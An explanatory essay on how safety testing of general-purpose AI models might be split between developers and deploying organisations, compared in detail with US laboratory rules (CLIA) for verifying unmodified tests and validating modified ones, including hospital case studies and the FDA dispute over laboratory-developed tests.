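# Dividing safety evaluation between frontier AI developers and the organisations that deploy their models

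## Developers, deployers and the comparison with medical laboratories

A handful of companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and test them for safety before release. Many more organisations, the deployers, build these models into their own products and use them in hospitals, banks and software firms, often after adapting them. A deployer knows its own workplace, which the developer sees little of, but it knows little about how the developer made the model. Dividing safety testing between them means deciding which results the deployer can take from the developer and which tests it has to run itself.

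Suppose two hospitals adopt the same model to summarise patients' notes. The first uses it as the developer supplies it. The second fine-tunes it first, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, in this case the hospital's own records. The developer has published test results, such as how well the model answers medical questions, how often it refuses dangerous requests, and whether it could help someone build a weapon. The first hospital is running the model that was tested, though on notes the developer has never seen. The second is running a modified model that those tests did not cover. Which of the developer's results can each hospital still use?

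Both hospitals closely resemble real ones, although the real ones used different models. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes how UC San Diego Health tested a summarising tool before deployment. Epic, which makes the hospital's records software, had built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4, with one fixed prompt for every site. Ten physicians ran it on recent patient records in a test environment and commented on 147 summaries. Reviewers sorted the comments and counted 71 favourable ones, 46 about missing information and 5 about hallucinations (statements the notes did not support). One of those five concerned a serious error, in which the summary called a patient's narrowed heart valve moderate although a cardiology note had called it "severe".

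At the Cantonal Hospital Aarau in Switzerland, by contrast, Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mixtral 8×7B, a model whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. They trained it separately for three kinds of hospital stay, on between 1,028 and 1,920 past cases each. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, they report that nine physicians scored its discharge notes on a scale from 9 to 45. The fine-tuned model got a median of 33, against 28 for the same model with instructions alone and 32 when the instructions included four worked examples. All the tests concerned the notes, and Burn and colleagues report none of whether the training had changed what the model would refuse to do. That is understandable in a study of note-writing, but as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On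 Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.

### The parties

In the San Diego case, OpenAI trained the model, Epic wrote the prompt and built the tool, and the hospital's physicians read the output. Williams and colleagues describe a longer chain, which runs from the suppliers of computing power and training data, through the model's developer, to hosting services such as Hugging Face and Amazon Bedrock. It then continues to the companies that modify models, the app stores that distribute the products, and the users. One company can hold several of these positions.

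Here, a deployer is any organisation that uses someone else's model, whether or not it changes the model. A modifier is a deployer or other company that changes the model. San Diego and Aarau are both deployers, and Aarau is also a modifier. EU law uses "deployer" more narrowly, for whoever uses a finished AI system. The European Commission calls a company that builds a general-purpose model into such a system a "downstream provider", and the model's developer is normally its "provider". In the EU's terms, Epic would be a downstream provider and the San Diego hospital a deployer.

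Williams and colleagues put the number of modifiers in the thousands. They cite a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to 18,000 by the end of that year. Modifiers range from single hobbyists to multinationals, so any division of testing has to work for people and organisations with very different skills and budgets.

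### Four ways to adapt a model

The simplest way for a deployer to fit a model to its work is to write instructions, usually in a system prompt, which the model receives before each request. A hospital might tell the model to list current medicines first and never to propose a diagnosis. Most deployers seem to do no more than this to adapt the model itself. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. They found that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models without training them further. Of the 20 teams, 17 used closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, so these figures are at best a rough guide to the wider population.

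A deployer can also give the model documents to read. In retrieval, software searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel set up such a system at a Brussels university hospital, where 28 physicians used it for a month (*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, 2025). The model, Qwen3-235B, drew on patient data, the hospital's own documents and medical literature. The hospital did not need to retrain the model, but its answers to physicians then depended partly on which documents the search found.

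Tools also let the model act, for example by searching the web, querying a database or booking an appointment. Engineers call the software that supplies the tools, memory and instructions a scaffold. A model that can change a prescription poses quite different risks from one that can only write a summary, even if their weights are identical. Scaffolds can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues report an analysis of prompting, tool use, scaffolding and similar techniques, in which most raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A deployer with a good scaffold may therefore get better performance from a model than the developer did when testing it.

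Further training is the only one of the four methods that changes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can do it to an open-weight model, as Aarau did. For a closed model, the developer decides whether to allow it, and developers' policies are diverging. OpenAI stopped offering self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing ones after 6 January 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* tells customers how to train Gemini 3.5 Flash and recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, on Microsoft's blog, davevoutila (2026) announced that current customers would keep the option for longer and put the number using fine-tuned versions in the hundreds. The fine-tuning hospital could therefore still start from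 some closed models, but it has fewer to choose from than before.

A deployer that never touches a model's weights may still have to move to a successor when the developer retires the model. OpenAI shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on its own service in March 2026, and it usually gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and tests become so closely fitted to one model that an upgrade can break a working system, and that some teams keep old models running beside new ones for this reason.

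### Three things an evaluation can measure

"Safety testing" covers at least three questions, and a model can do well on one of them and badly on another.

The most basic thing to evaluate is what the model can do, such as whether it can summarise a forty-page chart or find a security flaw in a hospital's network. Developers pay particular attention to dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could give serious help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In these tests, testers try to bring out the most the model can do, so a weak result may mean only that they did not try hard enough.

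A model's behaviour, meaning whether it refuses what it should and otherwise acts as its developer and deployer intend, is separate from its capabilities. A model may know how to make a poison and reliably decline to explain it. A summarising model may be able to report a diagnosis correctly but still tend to invent one when the notes are sparse. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice directs developers to examine a model's "propensities", such as a tendency to hallucinate, as well as its capabilities. Behaviour can also change with the instructions a model is given. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-playing chatbots, argues that developers' published tests rarely examine how safety varies when the system prompt gives the model a different persona.

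The remaining question is whether the model works in a particular setting, with its own patients, records and staff. The San Diego physicians were testing this. GPT-4 could summarise text, but their most common complaint was missing information. Kahl and colleagues think this was partly due to the use of a single prompt, since emergency physicians and primary care physicians look for different things in a chart. The tool's limit on input length also excluded some notes. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a larger test at a Dutch academic hospital, in which eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing whether a physician or the model had written each one. The total quality scores did not differ, but the model's summaries were less complete, and both reviewers trusted only 85% of them, compared with 95% of the physicians'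 summaries.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar division, but by method of testing. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* lists model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming to try to provoke failures, and field testing to see what happens in regular use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports a pilot that put seven applications from five organisations through all three.

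These distinctions suggest a rough division of labour. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns developers the tests that need direct access to the model or its training data, including tests for dangerous capabilities. It assigns deployers the tasks for which they have better information or more opportunity to act than anyone else. On that basis, the hospital that uses the model as supplied would rely on the developer's weapons tests and check the summaries itself. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes a way for deployers to test their own applications, warns that such tests may shift the burden away from frontier developers, when they should only complement the developers' work.

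Responsibility for evaluating behaviour is harder to assign, as the fine-tuning hospital shows. The developer tested the model's refusals before the hospital changed the weights. The position paper *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that safety results hold only for one specific release, and that anyone who fine-tunes the model must evaluate it again. But the hospital may not be able to do this. Williams and colleagues observe that modifiers often have too little information about a model, or too little access to it, to find out what they have changed, while developers cannot foresee every modification. A rule that assigns all the evaluation to one side will run into one of these problems.

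### The laboratory rule

Medical laboratories in the United States have worked for more than twenty years under a rule that divides the evaluation of a test between its maker and the laboratory that uses it. The rule is part of the regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), the law by which the federal government certifies and inspects laboratories. According to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2015), a laboratory that introduces a test cleared or approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and doesn't modify it has to do only a short check, known as verification. It must show that it can match the maker's stated performance on its own premises and that the maker's normal values suit its own patients. A laboratory that modifies the test must instead establish the test's performance itself through a full study, usually called validation.

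The comparison is promising because test makers and model developers are in similar positions. The maker of a blood test sells the same product to many laboratories. It would be wasteful for each laboratory to repeat the maker's studies, and the maker cannot inspect every site. Sites do differ, and the regulations require laboratories to monitor water quality, humidity and fluctuations in the electricity supply where these matter to the test. A model developer also has many customers, and cannot see the prompts, documents and patients that its model will encounter. The laboratory rule also requires more of users who change the product, which gives the extra work to the party that knows what changed. Under the same rule, the hospital that uses the model as supplied would have to run a short local check, and the hospital that fine-tunes it would have to run a full study.

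*Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine* (Herman, Reece and Weissman, 2024) proposed overseeing medical AI through a framework modelled on laboratory regulation. In 2026, ADLM, an American association for laboratory medicine, recommended laboratory quality systems for clinical AI. Extending this approach to the safety of general-purpose models is a bigger step, because evaluations would have to cover refusals and dangerous capabilities as well as clinical accuracy.

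A laboratory can use the short check only if two conditions are met. One is that the maker has published a specification stating how accurate and consistent the test is, and over what range of results, so the laboratory has definite figures to reproduce. Without those figures, the rule requires the laboratory to do the full study even if it has changed nothing. For a general-purpose model, even deciding what belongs in the specification takes some work, because the model has no fixed list of uses, whereas a blood test measures one substance or a few.

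The other condition is outside review. A laboratory can use the short check only for tests that the FDA has cleared or approved, so a body other than the seller has examined the product before the laboratory relies on it. A test that is not subject to FDA review needs the full study, even if the maker's figures look good. The hospital that uses the model as supplied would therefore have to ask which of the developer's figures it can try to reproduce on its own notes, and who besides the developer has checked them.

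## How a laboratory checks an unmodified test and a modified one

The laboratory rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations at 42 CFR 493.1253. Paragraph (b)(1) sets out the short check for an unmodified test. Paragraph (b)(2) sets out the full study, which a laboratory must do for a modified test or one it develops itself. The laboratory must finish the check or study before it reports any patient's results. Paragraph (b)(3) requires it to base its routine controls on what it found, and paragraph (c) requires it to keep records.

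The rule covers tests that a laboratory introduced on or after 24 April 2003. CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025), which guides government inspectors, applies it to individual instruments as well as to types of test. A laboratory that has measured cholesterol for years must still check a new cholesterol analyser. If it owns two identical analysers, it must check both, as well as any third that the supplier lends it while one is under repair. A laboratory that moves to another building must make sure the move has not affected its tests.

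### Checking a test as sold

Suppose a hospital laboratory buys a glucose test for its chemistry analyser. The FDA has cleared the test for serum, the liquid that remains after blood clots. The maker states that results fall within 3% of the true value, that repeated results vary by no more than 2%, and that the test can measure glucose from 10 to 600 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). It gives a normal range of 70 to 99 mg/dL for healthy fasting adults. These figures and the laboratory's results below are invented for illustration. The main sample sizes come from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which publishes study designs for laboratories.

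The laboratory has to show that the assay is accurate, meaning that its results are correct. CMS's *Verification of Performance Specifications*, a brochure for laboratories, suggests testing materials whose values are already known. Another option is to split patients' samples and run one half by a method already shown to be accurate. The laboratory also has to show that the assay is precise, meaning that the same sample gives nearly the same result across different runs, days and staff. An assay that always reads 10 mg/dL too high is precise but not accurate. If the system is fully automated, one person can run the precision check, because a change of staff should make no difference.

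One experiment can verify both accuracy and precision. In CLSI's *User Verification of Precision Implementation Guide*, the laboratory measures each of two samples five times a day for five days, which gives 25 results per sample. Say the first sample is known to contain 90 mg/dL, and its 25 results average 91.2 with a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of 1.6. The bias is then (91.2 − 90) ÷ 90, or 1.3%. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average, is 1.6 ÷ 91.2, or 1.8%. Both figures are within the maker's limits. If the figures for the second sample, at 250 mg/dL, are also within the limits, the laboratory has verified accuracy and precision with 50 measurements.

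The five-day design is quite a weak test of the maker's claims. *User Verification of Precision and Estimation of Bias* (Carey, 2014), the full guideline behind it, warns that it has "relatively weak power" to reject a claim about precision. The laboratory rejects the claim only if an assay that met it would produce results at least as scattered less than 5% of the time. Suppose the assay's true coefficient of variation is 2.5%, a quarter worse than the maker states. By a rough calculation, it would pass about half the time with 25 results for a sample, and about one time in eight with 80, if the results vary independently.

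Carey intends the design for assays whose performance a larger, longer study has already established. The short check can reveal a badly set up analyser or a spoiled shipment of chemicals. It will often miss a modest exaggeration in the maker's performance claims, so most of the laboratory's confidence comes from the maker's original study and the FDA's review.

The laboratory must next verify the reportable range, the span of values over which the assay gives accurate results. It can do this by measuring samples of known value near each end. If the assay correctly measures samples containing 15 and 580 mg/dL, the laboratory can report results only from 15 to 580, even if the maker claims 10 to 600. When a patient's result is above 580, the laboratory can report "greater than 580", dilute the sample and measure it again, or send the sample to another laboratory. Measuring each of the two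 known samples three times adds six measurements.

Normal values, called reference intervals in the rule, require a different kind of check because they depend on the patients as well as the product. They typically cover 95% of healthy people. The maker's interval may not fit a hospital whose patients differ from the people the maker studied, for instance in age or sex, so the laboratory has to verify that the interval is appropriate for its own patients. LaValley and Graff (2022) report that CLSI accepts a subjective assessment, a small study or a larger one with 60 to 120 people, and describe a study of 20 people as the standard approach.

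The laboratory tests 20 healthy people and, under CLSI's guide, checks whether more than two have results outside the maker's interval. *Performance Verification of High Sensitivity Analyzer for TAT, PIC, TM, and t-PAIC*, a study of an analyser for blood-clotting markers, set out what to do if three or more do. The laboratory tests another 20 people, and if three or more of them also have results outside the interval, it establishes its own interval.

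Even a perfect interval leaves out 5% of healthy people, so three or more of the first 20 will fall outside it about 8% of the time. Testing a second group protects against this false alarm. But an interval that left out 15% of the hospital's healthy patients, three times as many as it should, would still pass on the first group about 40% of the time, and the second attempt raises that chance to about 65%. Again, the check often misses moderate discrepancies, though it is good at finding large ones.

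In total, the laboratory has made 76 measurements over about a week, not counting controls. The regulation specifies none of these sample sizes. CMS leaves them to the laboratory's director and senior technical staff, and says they may vary with the test and the number of patients. *Verification policies in Croatian medical biochemistry laboratories*, a survey from outside the CLIA system, suggests that laboratories with this freedom use it in very different ways. Of 59 laboratories, 27 checked precision with an earlier CLSI design, measuring two concentrations three times a day for five days. Another 21 used 20 different designs between them. When comparing one method with another, most used 20 samples or more, but seven said they used two or fewer.

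The maker can supply a procedure and suitable samples for the check, but the laboratory's staff must take part, and its director must approve the procedure and review the results. If a maker's representative has done the measurements, the laboratory must show that its own results agree with them, for example by testing samples of known value. The director and a clinical consultant must also decide whether the assay performs well enough for the physicians who will use it, because an assay could match every figure in the maker's leaflet and still be too imprecise for the hospital's purposes.

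The rule doesn't require the laboratory to repeat all of the maker's studies, such as those that find how little glucose the assay can detect or whether a common drug distorts the reading. Carey points out that the five-day design assumes an assay with acceptable precision and bias will have acceptable overall error, which may be wrong when other effects are important. A drug that interferes with the assay in one patient in fifty is unlikely to show up in two samples, however often the laboratory measures them.

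### What counts as a modification

CMS defines a modification as any change to the assay that could affect its performance, such as its accuracy or precision. The change only has to be capable of doing so, and a laboratory cannot skip the full study just because it expects no harm. The definition of a "test system" is broad too. In eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*, the government's online edition of the regulations, it includes the instructions along with the instrument, chemicals and supplies. A laboratory can therefore modify a test without altering anything in the box, by departing from the leaflet. (System prompts raise a similar question for AI models.)

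In many assays, the sample and a chemical react for a fixed incubation time before the instrument takes a reading. If a busy laboratory shortens that time, the reaction may be incomplete and the readings too low. Other changes on CMS's list include diluting a sample differently, leaving out a step, changing how staff handle specimens, and calibrating the instrument with a different material.

Changing a test's cutoff is also a modification, even though the chemistry stays the same. The cutoff is the value at which the result changes from negative to positive. If the laboratory lowers it, the test will find more people with the disease but will also give more healthy people a positive result. The maker measured the test's error rates at the old cutoff, so they no longer apply.

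Using a test for a new purpose can also count as modifying it, even if the laboratory follows every step of the procedure. CMS's examples are testing urine instead of plasma (the liquid part of unclotted blood), using a screening test for diagnosis, and reporting a numerical result from a test meant to give only a positive or negative one. CMS calls such uses "off-label" and warns that the maker's clinical data do not support them.

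Some changes require only a repeat of the short check. For example, CMS does not consider it a modification when a laboratory switches to another company's chemicals that the FDA has cleared for use with its instrument, but the laboratory has to verify the test's performance again. The exception makes sense because the FDA has already reviewed that combination, which it has not done for one the laboratory puts together itself.

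Modifying a test adds the most obligations when the test is "waived", as urine dipsticks and home glucose meters are. Waived tests are cleared by the FDA for home use, are simple and accurate enough that they rarely go wrong, or pose no reasonable risk of harm if performed incorrectly. A laboratory that follows the maker's instructions for a waived test does not even have to do the short check. If it departs from them, CMS treats the test as uncategorised, which automatically makes it "high complexity", the most heavily regulated category.

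Regulators normally score a test from 1 to 3 on each of seven criteria, such as how much training it takes and how much judgement its results require, and class it as high complexity only if the total is above 12. A modified waived test is classed as high complexity whatever its score would have been. For example, a laboratory that uses a urine dipstick on another body fluid must do the full study and becomes subject to routine inspection. A laboratory whose certificate covers only waived tests may not make the change. Modified moderate-complexity tests also become high complexity, and CDC's *Test Complexities* confirms that the same category applies to tests a laboratory has developed itself.

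This rule is severe for small changes because it takes a laboratory straight from no local testing to the most demanding kind. Its advantage is that nobody has to estimate how risky a change is before deciding which category applies. A clinic that has never evaluated a test would find that estimate difficult.

### Establishing the performance of a modified test

Kidney specialists at the hospital now ask the laboratory to measure glucose in urine. A raised level in a patient with normal blood glucose can point to a fault in the kidneys. The FDA has cleared the assay for serum only, so using it on urine is a modification, and the laboratory has to do the full study.

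The laboratory must now establish the accuracy, precision, reportable range and normal values that it previously had only to verify. It can no longer aim to reproduce the manufacturer's figures, because they describe the test in a different fluid. The normal range of 70 to 99 mg/dL doesn't apply to urine, since healthy people have hardly any glucose in it. CMS's regulation also requires the laboratory to establish analytical sensitivity, analytical specificity and any other characteristic that the test needs.

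Analytical sensitivity is the smallest amount of a substance that the assay can distinguish from none. It matters little for glucose in serum, which rarely falls as low as 10 mg/dL, but it matters more for urine, which often contains less than that in a healthy person. To check it, the laboratory can repeatedly measure a glucose-free blank and a urine sample with very little glucose, and see how well it can separate the two sets of results. CMS lets a laboratory keep the lower limit of the maker's range if it can show that the modification has not affected that limit. So some of the maker's evidence may still be usable after a modification, but only once the laboratory has shown that it still applies.

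Analytical specificity is how well the assay measures only its target substance. Urine contains concentrated waste products, and often medicines and vitamins, some of which can interfere with glucose assays. The laboratory has to document what may interfere, using the product information, published research or its own experiments. To test vitamin C, for example, it could add a known amount to urine whose glucose it has already measured, and see whether the result changes.

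The "other" characteristics depend on the test. For urine glucose, one would be how long a sample keeps, because bacteria in the urine can consume the sugar during storage. The maker's storage advice for serum does not cover this.

The laboratory also needs a longer study of precision. CLSI states that the five-day design is not for establishing the precision of a new test. *Evaluation of Precision of Quantitative Measurement Procedures* (McEnroe, 2014) gives a standard design with two measurements in each of two runs a day over 20 days, for a total of 80 results per sample. It is addressed mainly to test makers and to users who want to determine performance themselves. A laboratory that modifies a test is in much the same position as a maker. The extra days help to show slow changes that a single week could miss, such as those that occur as chemicals age.

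To check accuracy, the laboratory could split at least 40 urine samples with another laboratory whose method has already proved accurate. This example borrows the minimum of 40 from the guidance on comparing specimen types in *Assessment of Equivalence or Suitability of Specimen Types* (Berman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025). A laboratory measuring an entirely new substance may have no accurate method to compare with. CMS then allows it to use research showing that the results correspond to patients' actual condition.

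Establishing normal values requires the largest group of people. CLSI accepts an interval for later verification only if the original study tested at least 120 people, six times as many as the laboratory tested for serum. That minimum applies to each group with its own interval, according to redOrbit's *CLSI Releases Guidelines for Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals*. If men and women need separate intervals, the laboratory has to find 240 healthy volunteers.

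The table below compares the checks for an unmodified test and a modified one, assuming a single range of normal values for all adults. The study designs for precision and normal values come from CLSI. The sample sizes for reportable range, sensitivity, specificity and storage are plausible illustrations.

| Characteristic | Serum, as sold | Urine, as modified |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2 samples × 25 results = 50 | 3 samples × 80 results = 240 |
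| Accuracy | Same 50 results | 40 samples, split with another laboratory |
| Reportable range | 2 samples × 3 results = 6 | 5 samples × 3 results = 15 |
| Normal values | 20 people | 120 people |
| Analytical sensitivity | Maker's figure | 20 blank and 20 low results = 40 |
| Analytical specificity | Maker's data | 5 substances × 2 amounts × 3 results = 30 |
| Storage time | Maker's instructions | 10 samples × 3 times = 30 |
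| Measurements in the laboratory | 76 | 515 |
| Days of precision testing | 5 | 20 |

Checking the modified test takes nearly seven times as many measurements, and much of the difficulty is in designing the study. For urine, the laboratory has to decide which substances might interfere, find another laboratory to compare with, recruit the volunteers and work out how good the assay needs to be. The shorter check for serum has a known right answer and mostly needs someone who can follow a procedure.

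A laboratory does not always have to do this much. The rule requires each characteristic only "as applicable", and Berman and colleagues explain why a new specimen type may not require a complete repeat of the original validation. In their approach, the laboratory first asks whether there is a known medical reason to test the new fluid. It then assesses the risks, chooses which aspects of performance to examine, and sets acceptance criteria. After that, it chooses an experiment based on how closely the new fluid resembles the old one.

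Serum and plasma are similar enough for a laboratory to test whether they give equivalent results. Urine differs too much from serum for that comparison, partly because of its glucose concentration, so the laboratory has to judge the urine assay against what physicians need from it. CLSI's *Is It Necessary to Perform a Full Validation* says that for a similar fluid the studies resemble those for verifying an established test. A laboratory that moved from serum to plasma could probably justify far fewer than 515 measurements. Any change that could affect performance makes the laboratory responsible for the evidence, but in practice the amount it needs depends on how far the change departs from what the manufacturer tested.

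### Turning the results into routine controls

An assay that works at first can fail later. Paragraph (b)(3) requires the laboratory to use the results of its initial checks to decide how it will calibrate the assay and use controls to keep checking it. Calibration means adjusting the instrument so that its readings match known concentrations. Controls are samples with known values that staff run alongside patients' samples to see whether the assay is still working.

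Based on the serum study, a laboratory that keeps using the 90 mg/dL sample as a control can expect readings around 91.2, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Laboratories commonly investigate when a control is more than two or three standard deviations from its average. Two standard deviations gives a range of 88.0 to 94.4, so a reading of 97 would be a clear sign that something had changed. Without the earlier study, the laboratory would have no good way to tell whether 97 was unusual.

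CMS notes that laboratories have traditionally tested controls at two concentrations every day. A laboratory can run them more often than the maker's instructions require, but not less often. It has to consider how stable the instrument and chemicals are, how often it runs the test, how much the result depends on the operator's technique, how experienced its staff are, and how often controls have failed. The controls should resemble patients' samples and go through the whole process. An instrument's electronic self-check does not count, because it may cover only part of that process. For the urine assay, this means finding or preparing controls that behave like urine.

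The laboratory must also confirm the calibration of most assays at least every six months, using a low, a middle and a high value. It must do so again after certain events, such as replacing a critical part or seeing an unexplained shift in the controls, and after a complete change of chemicals unless it can show that the new batch makes no difference. Some of these later checks therefore follow from changes that the laboratory did not choose to make.

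The regulations make the same distinction for maintenance. eCFR's *Standard* on maintenance requires a laboratory to follow the maker's schedule for an unmodified instrument. A laboratory that has modified its equipment or test has to write its own procedure, which must be good enough to keep the results accurate and reliable.

Paragraph (c) requires the laboratory to document all of this work. CMS expects it to record the actual measurements and observations, not just that the assay passed. An inspector can then see the 25 results behind a coefficient of variation of 1.8%, and a new director can compare them with results from a later year.

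The physician who ordered the test also learns when the laboratory has modified it. The patient's report must state that the laboratory determined the test's performance itself and that the FDA has not cleared or approved the test, according to *CLIA Corner* (2019), a newsletter from Iowa's public health laboratory, the State Hygienic Laboratory. The hospital would include this statement with its urine glucose results but not with serum results from the same analyser.

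## What stands behind the laboratory's own checks, and how well it works

A physician may read in a patient's test report that the laboratory determined the test's performance itself, but will rarely see the study behind that statement. CLIA gives the physician other reasons to trust the result. A named director is responsible for the study, the laboratory rechecks its calibration, an outside body sends it samples to measure, and inspectors visit every two years.

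### The director, the samples and the inspectors

Every laboratory must have a director who is responsible for the quality of its testing. The College of American Pathologists (CAP, 2026) accredits more than 8,300 laboratories under CLIA. Its checklists require the director to ensure that staff have properly verified or validated each new test before using it on patients. The same requirement applies to AI and machine-learning algorithms, so a director can't rely on the vendor's claims alone when installing software that reads tissue slides.

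The director's judgement matters more when the laboratory has modified a test and has no manufacturer's figures to compare with its own. The rules therefore set stricter requirements for directors of laboratories that do high-complexity testing, which includes every modified test. To direct one, a doctoral scientist needs board certification and, as CMS has clarified, a total of two years' relevant laboratory experience.

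The six-monthly calibration check can't make up for a gap in the original study. If nobody tested whether vitamin C distorts the urine assay, the assay will keep passing calibration checks that use samples without vitamin C.

In proficiency testing, an outside body sends the same samples to many laboratories and grades their answers. More than 36,000 CLIA-certified laboratories were enrolled in an approved programme in 2019, according to AHA's *CMS and CDC Rule would update proficiency testing requirements for CLIA laboratories*. Under the CLIA regulations, a laboratory typically receives five samples three times a year for each substance on an official list. Staff must test them the same way as patients' samples and may not compare answers with another laboratory. For a substance not on the list, the laboratory must check its accuracy some other way at least twice a year.

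Proficiency testing is the only one of the four supports that compares a laboratory's results with those of other laboratories. If a laboratory has calibrated its analyser with faulty material, its own controls may look fine for months, but its results on the proficiency samples will differ from everyone else's. However, staff know which samples come from the scheme and may take extra care with them. The scheme also won't reveal interference from a drug unless the organisers put that drug in a sample.

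Inspectors then look at the records of all this work. Laboratories pay for the inspections through fees. The Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Fees* (2022) reports that when CMS asked for comments in 2018, several respondents pointed out that it had not updated the fees since 1997. Some suggested that CMS review the fees every year so that they would cover the cost of inspecting laboratories every two years.

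### What inspectors see late or not at all

*FDA oversight of NSIGHT genomic research* (Milko, Chen and colleagues, 2019) identifies three limits to this system for tests that the FDA has not reviewed.

One difference is that the FDA examines a test before its maker can sell it, whereas CLIA inspectors review a laboratory's own validation study at the next routine visit, when the laboratory is already reporting results. If the hospital started offering its urine glucose test just after an inspection and ran it for 20 patients a week, it could report about 2,000 results before any outsider read the study. If the study is poor, the laboratory can correct the test, but physicians will already have acted on many of the results.

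The validation also holds only for the laboratory that did it, with its own staff, equipment and patients. A second hospital that wants to measure glucose in urine on the same model of analyser has to do its own study. This makes sense, because it might store its samples differently or treat sicker patients. But while a maker's study of one assay can serve hundreds of laboratories, laboratories that make the same modification each produce a small study of their own, and nobody has to combine the results.

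The most important limit is that CLIA covers whether a test measures correctly (analytical validity) but not whether the result means anything for the patient's health (clinical validity). The urine assay is analytically valid if it reads 5 mg/dL when the urine contains 5 mg/dL, and clinically valid if people with a raised reading and normal blood glucose are more likely to have the kidney fault that the specialists are looking for. The laboratory could complete all 515 measurements in the full study without testing a patient who has the fault.

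The FDA's review covers this question for cleared tests. Milko and colleagues describe the two systems as complementary, with the FDA examining the product and CLIA the laboratory. If a laboratory modifies a cleared test, the FDA's review no longer covers the version it uses, and CLIA has no equivalent review.

### The dispute over laboratory-developed tests

The gap is larger for laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and uses without FDA clearance. The FDA had long regarded them as medical devices but mostly chose not to enforce its device rules against them. On 6 May 2024 it issued a rule to end that practice. Its only change to the regulations was to add "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to the definition of diagnostic products.

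The American Clinical Laboratory Association, which represents laboratory companies, sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in eastern Texas set the rule aside. The FDA removed the ten words that September in *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025). It did not ask for public comment, saying that it was only carrying out the court's order.

The association's central argument, made in a letter to Senator Bill Cassidy a month before the rule came out, was that a laboratory-developed test is a service and not a device (ACLA, 2024). A company makes, labels and ships a pacemaker or a test kit. In a laboratory-developed test, professionals use tools and methods to provide information about a patient, and only the result leaves the laboratory. In the association's view, there is therefore no product for manufacturing and packaging rules to cover.

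The argument is stronger as a reading of the law than as a reason to leave the tests alone. A wrong cancer result is just as bad for the patient when it comes from a service. Laboratories also had practical objections. CAP made rescinding the FDA's rule its highest priority and was mainly concerned that patients would lose access to important tests.

Milko and colleagues had some experience of FDA review through their work in a group of four research projects, funded by the National Institutes of Health, on sequencing the genomes of newborn babies. The FDA asked all four to submit their plans before they enrolled anyone. The researchers said the process delayed the studies by ten months on average and significantly narrowed two of them. A team in San Francisco had planned to tell parents about gene variants that affect how their children respond to medicines. It planned to confirm these findings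 with a test that physicians already used routinely, but the FDA wanted a different method or more validation data, and the team dropped that part of the project.

For its part, the FDA told a team in Boston and Houston that their sequencing covered thousands of genes, so nobody could anticipate which conditions it would reveal or which treatment decisions would follow. The developer of a general-purpose model has much the same difficulty. The sequencing projects were research, and the FDA handled them under a different procedure from the one the 2024 rule would have applied to ordinary laboratory tests. Still, they suggest that review before use is slow for tests with no fixed list of purposes.

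The best case for the rule is in the FDA's own figures. When the agency withdrew the rule, it had to estimate the consequences, and it did so by reversing its earlier estimates. Over 20 years, the country would save about $1.4 billion a year in costs but forgo benefits worth about $3.7 billion a year, a net loss of about $2.3 billion a year. These are central estimates in 2024 dollars, with future amounts discounted at 7%.

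The estimates are very uncertain, though. The forgone benefits could be anywhere from $1.0 billion to $11.8 billion, and the savings from $0.7 billion to $3.9 billion. Because these ranges overlap, the FDA accepts that the rule might have done more harm than good. The figures also leave out any effect on innovation, which is one of the laboratories' main concerns.

A bill now before Congress, the *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (2026), would give the laboratories much of what they want while conceding part of the FDA's case. It would amend CLIA to address laboratory-developed tests directly. According to ASCP's *New Legislation Clarifies CMS Authority Over Laboratory Developed Tests* (2026), the bill would confirm that CMS, not the FDA, oversees these tests. It would also have CMS set up a public database of how the tests perform and how laboratories validated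 them.

*CMS RFI* (2026), a post on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy that relies on an AI-written summary, adds that the bill would require laboratories to have reasonable assurance of both analytical and clinical validity and to report serious errors. Outside review before use would generally remain optional. If that summary is right, the bill would address the missing question of clinical validity and make the scattered evidence easier to find, but inspectors would still usually arrive after testing had begun.

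### Whether changed tests do worse

Both sides in the dispute make assumptions about how well laboratories' own tests perform. Proficiency schemes provide some evidence, because they send the same samples to laboratories that use a manufacturer's kit and to those that use their own version of the test.

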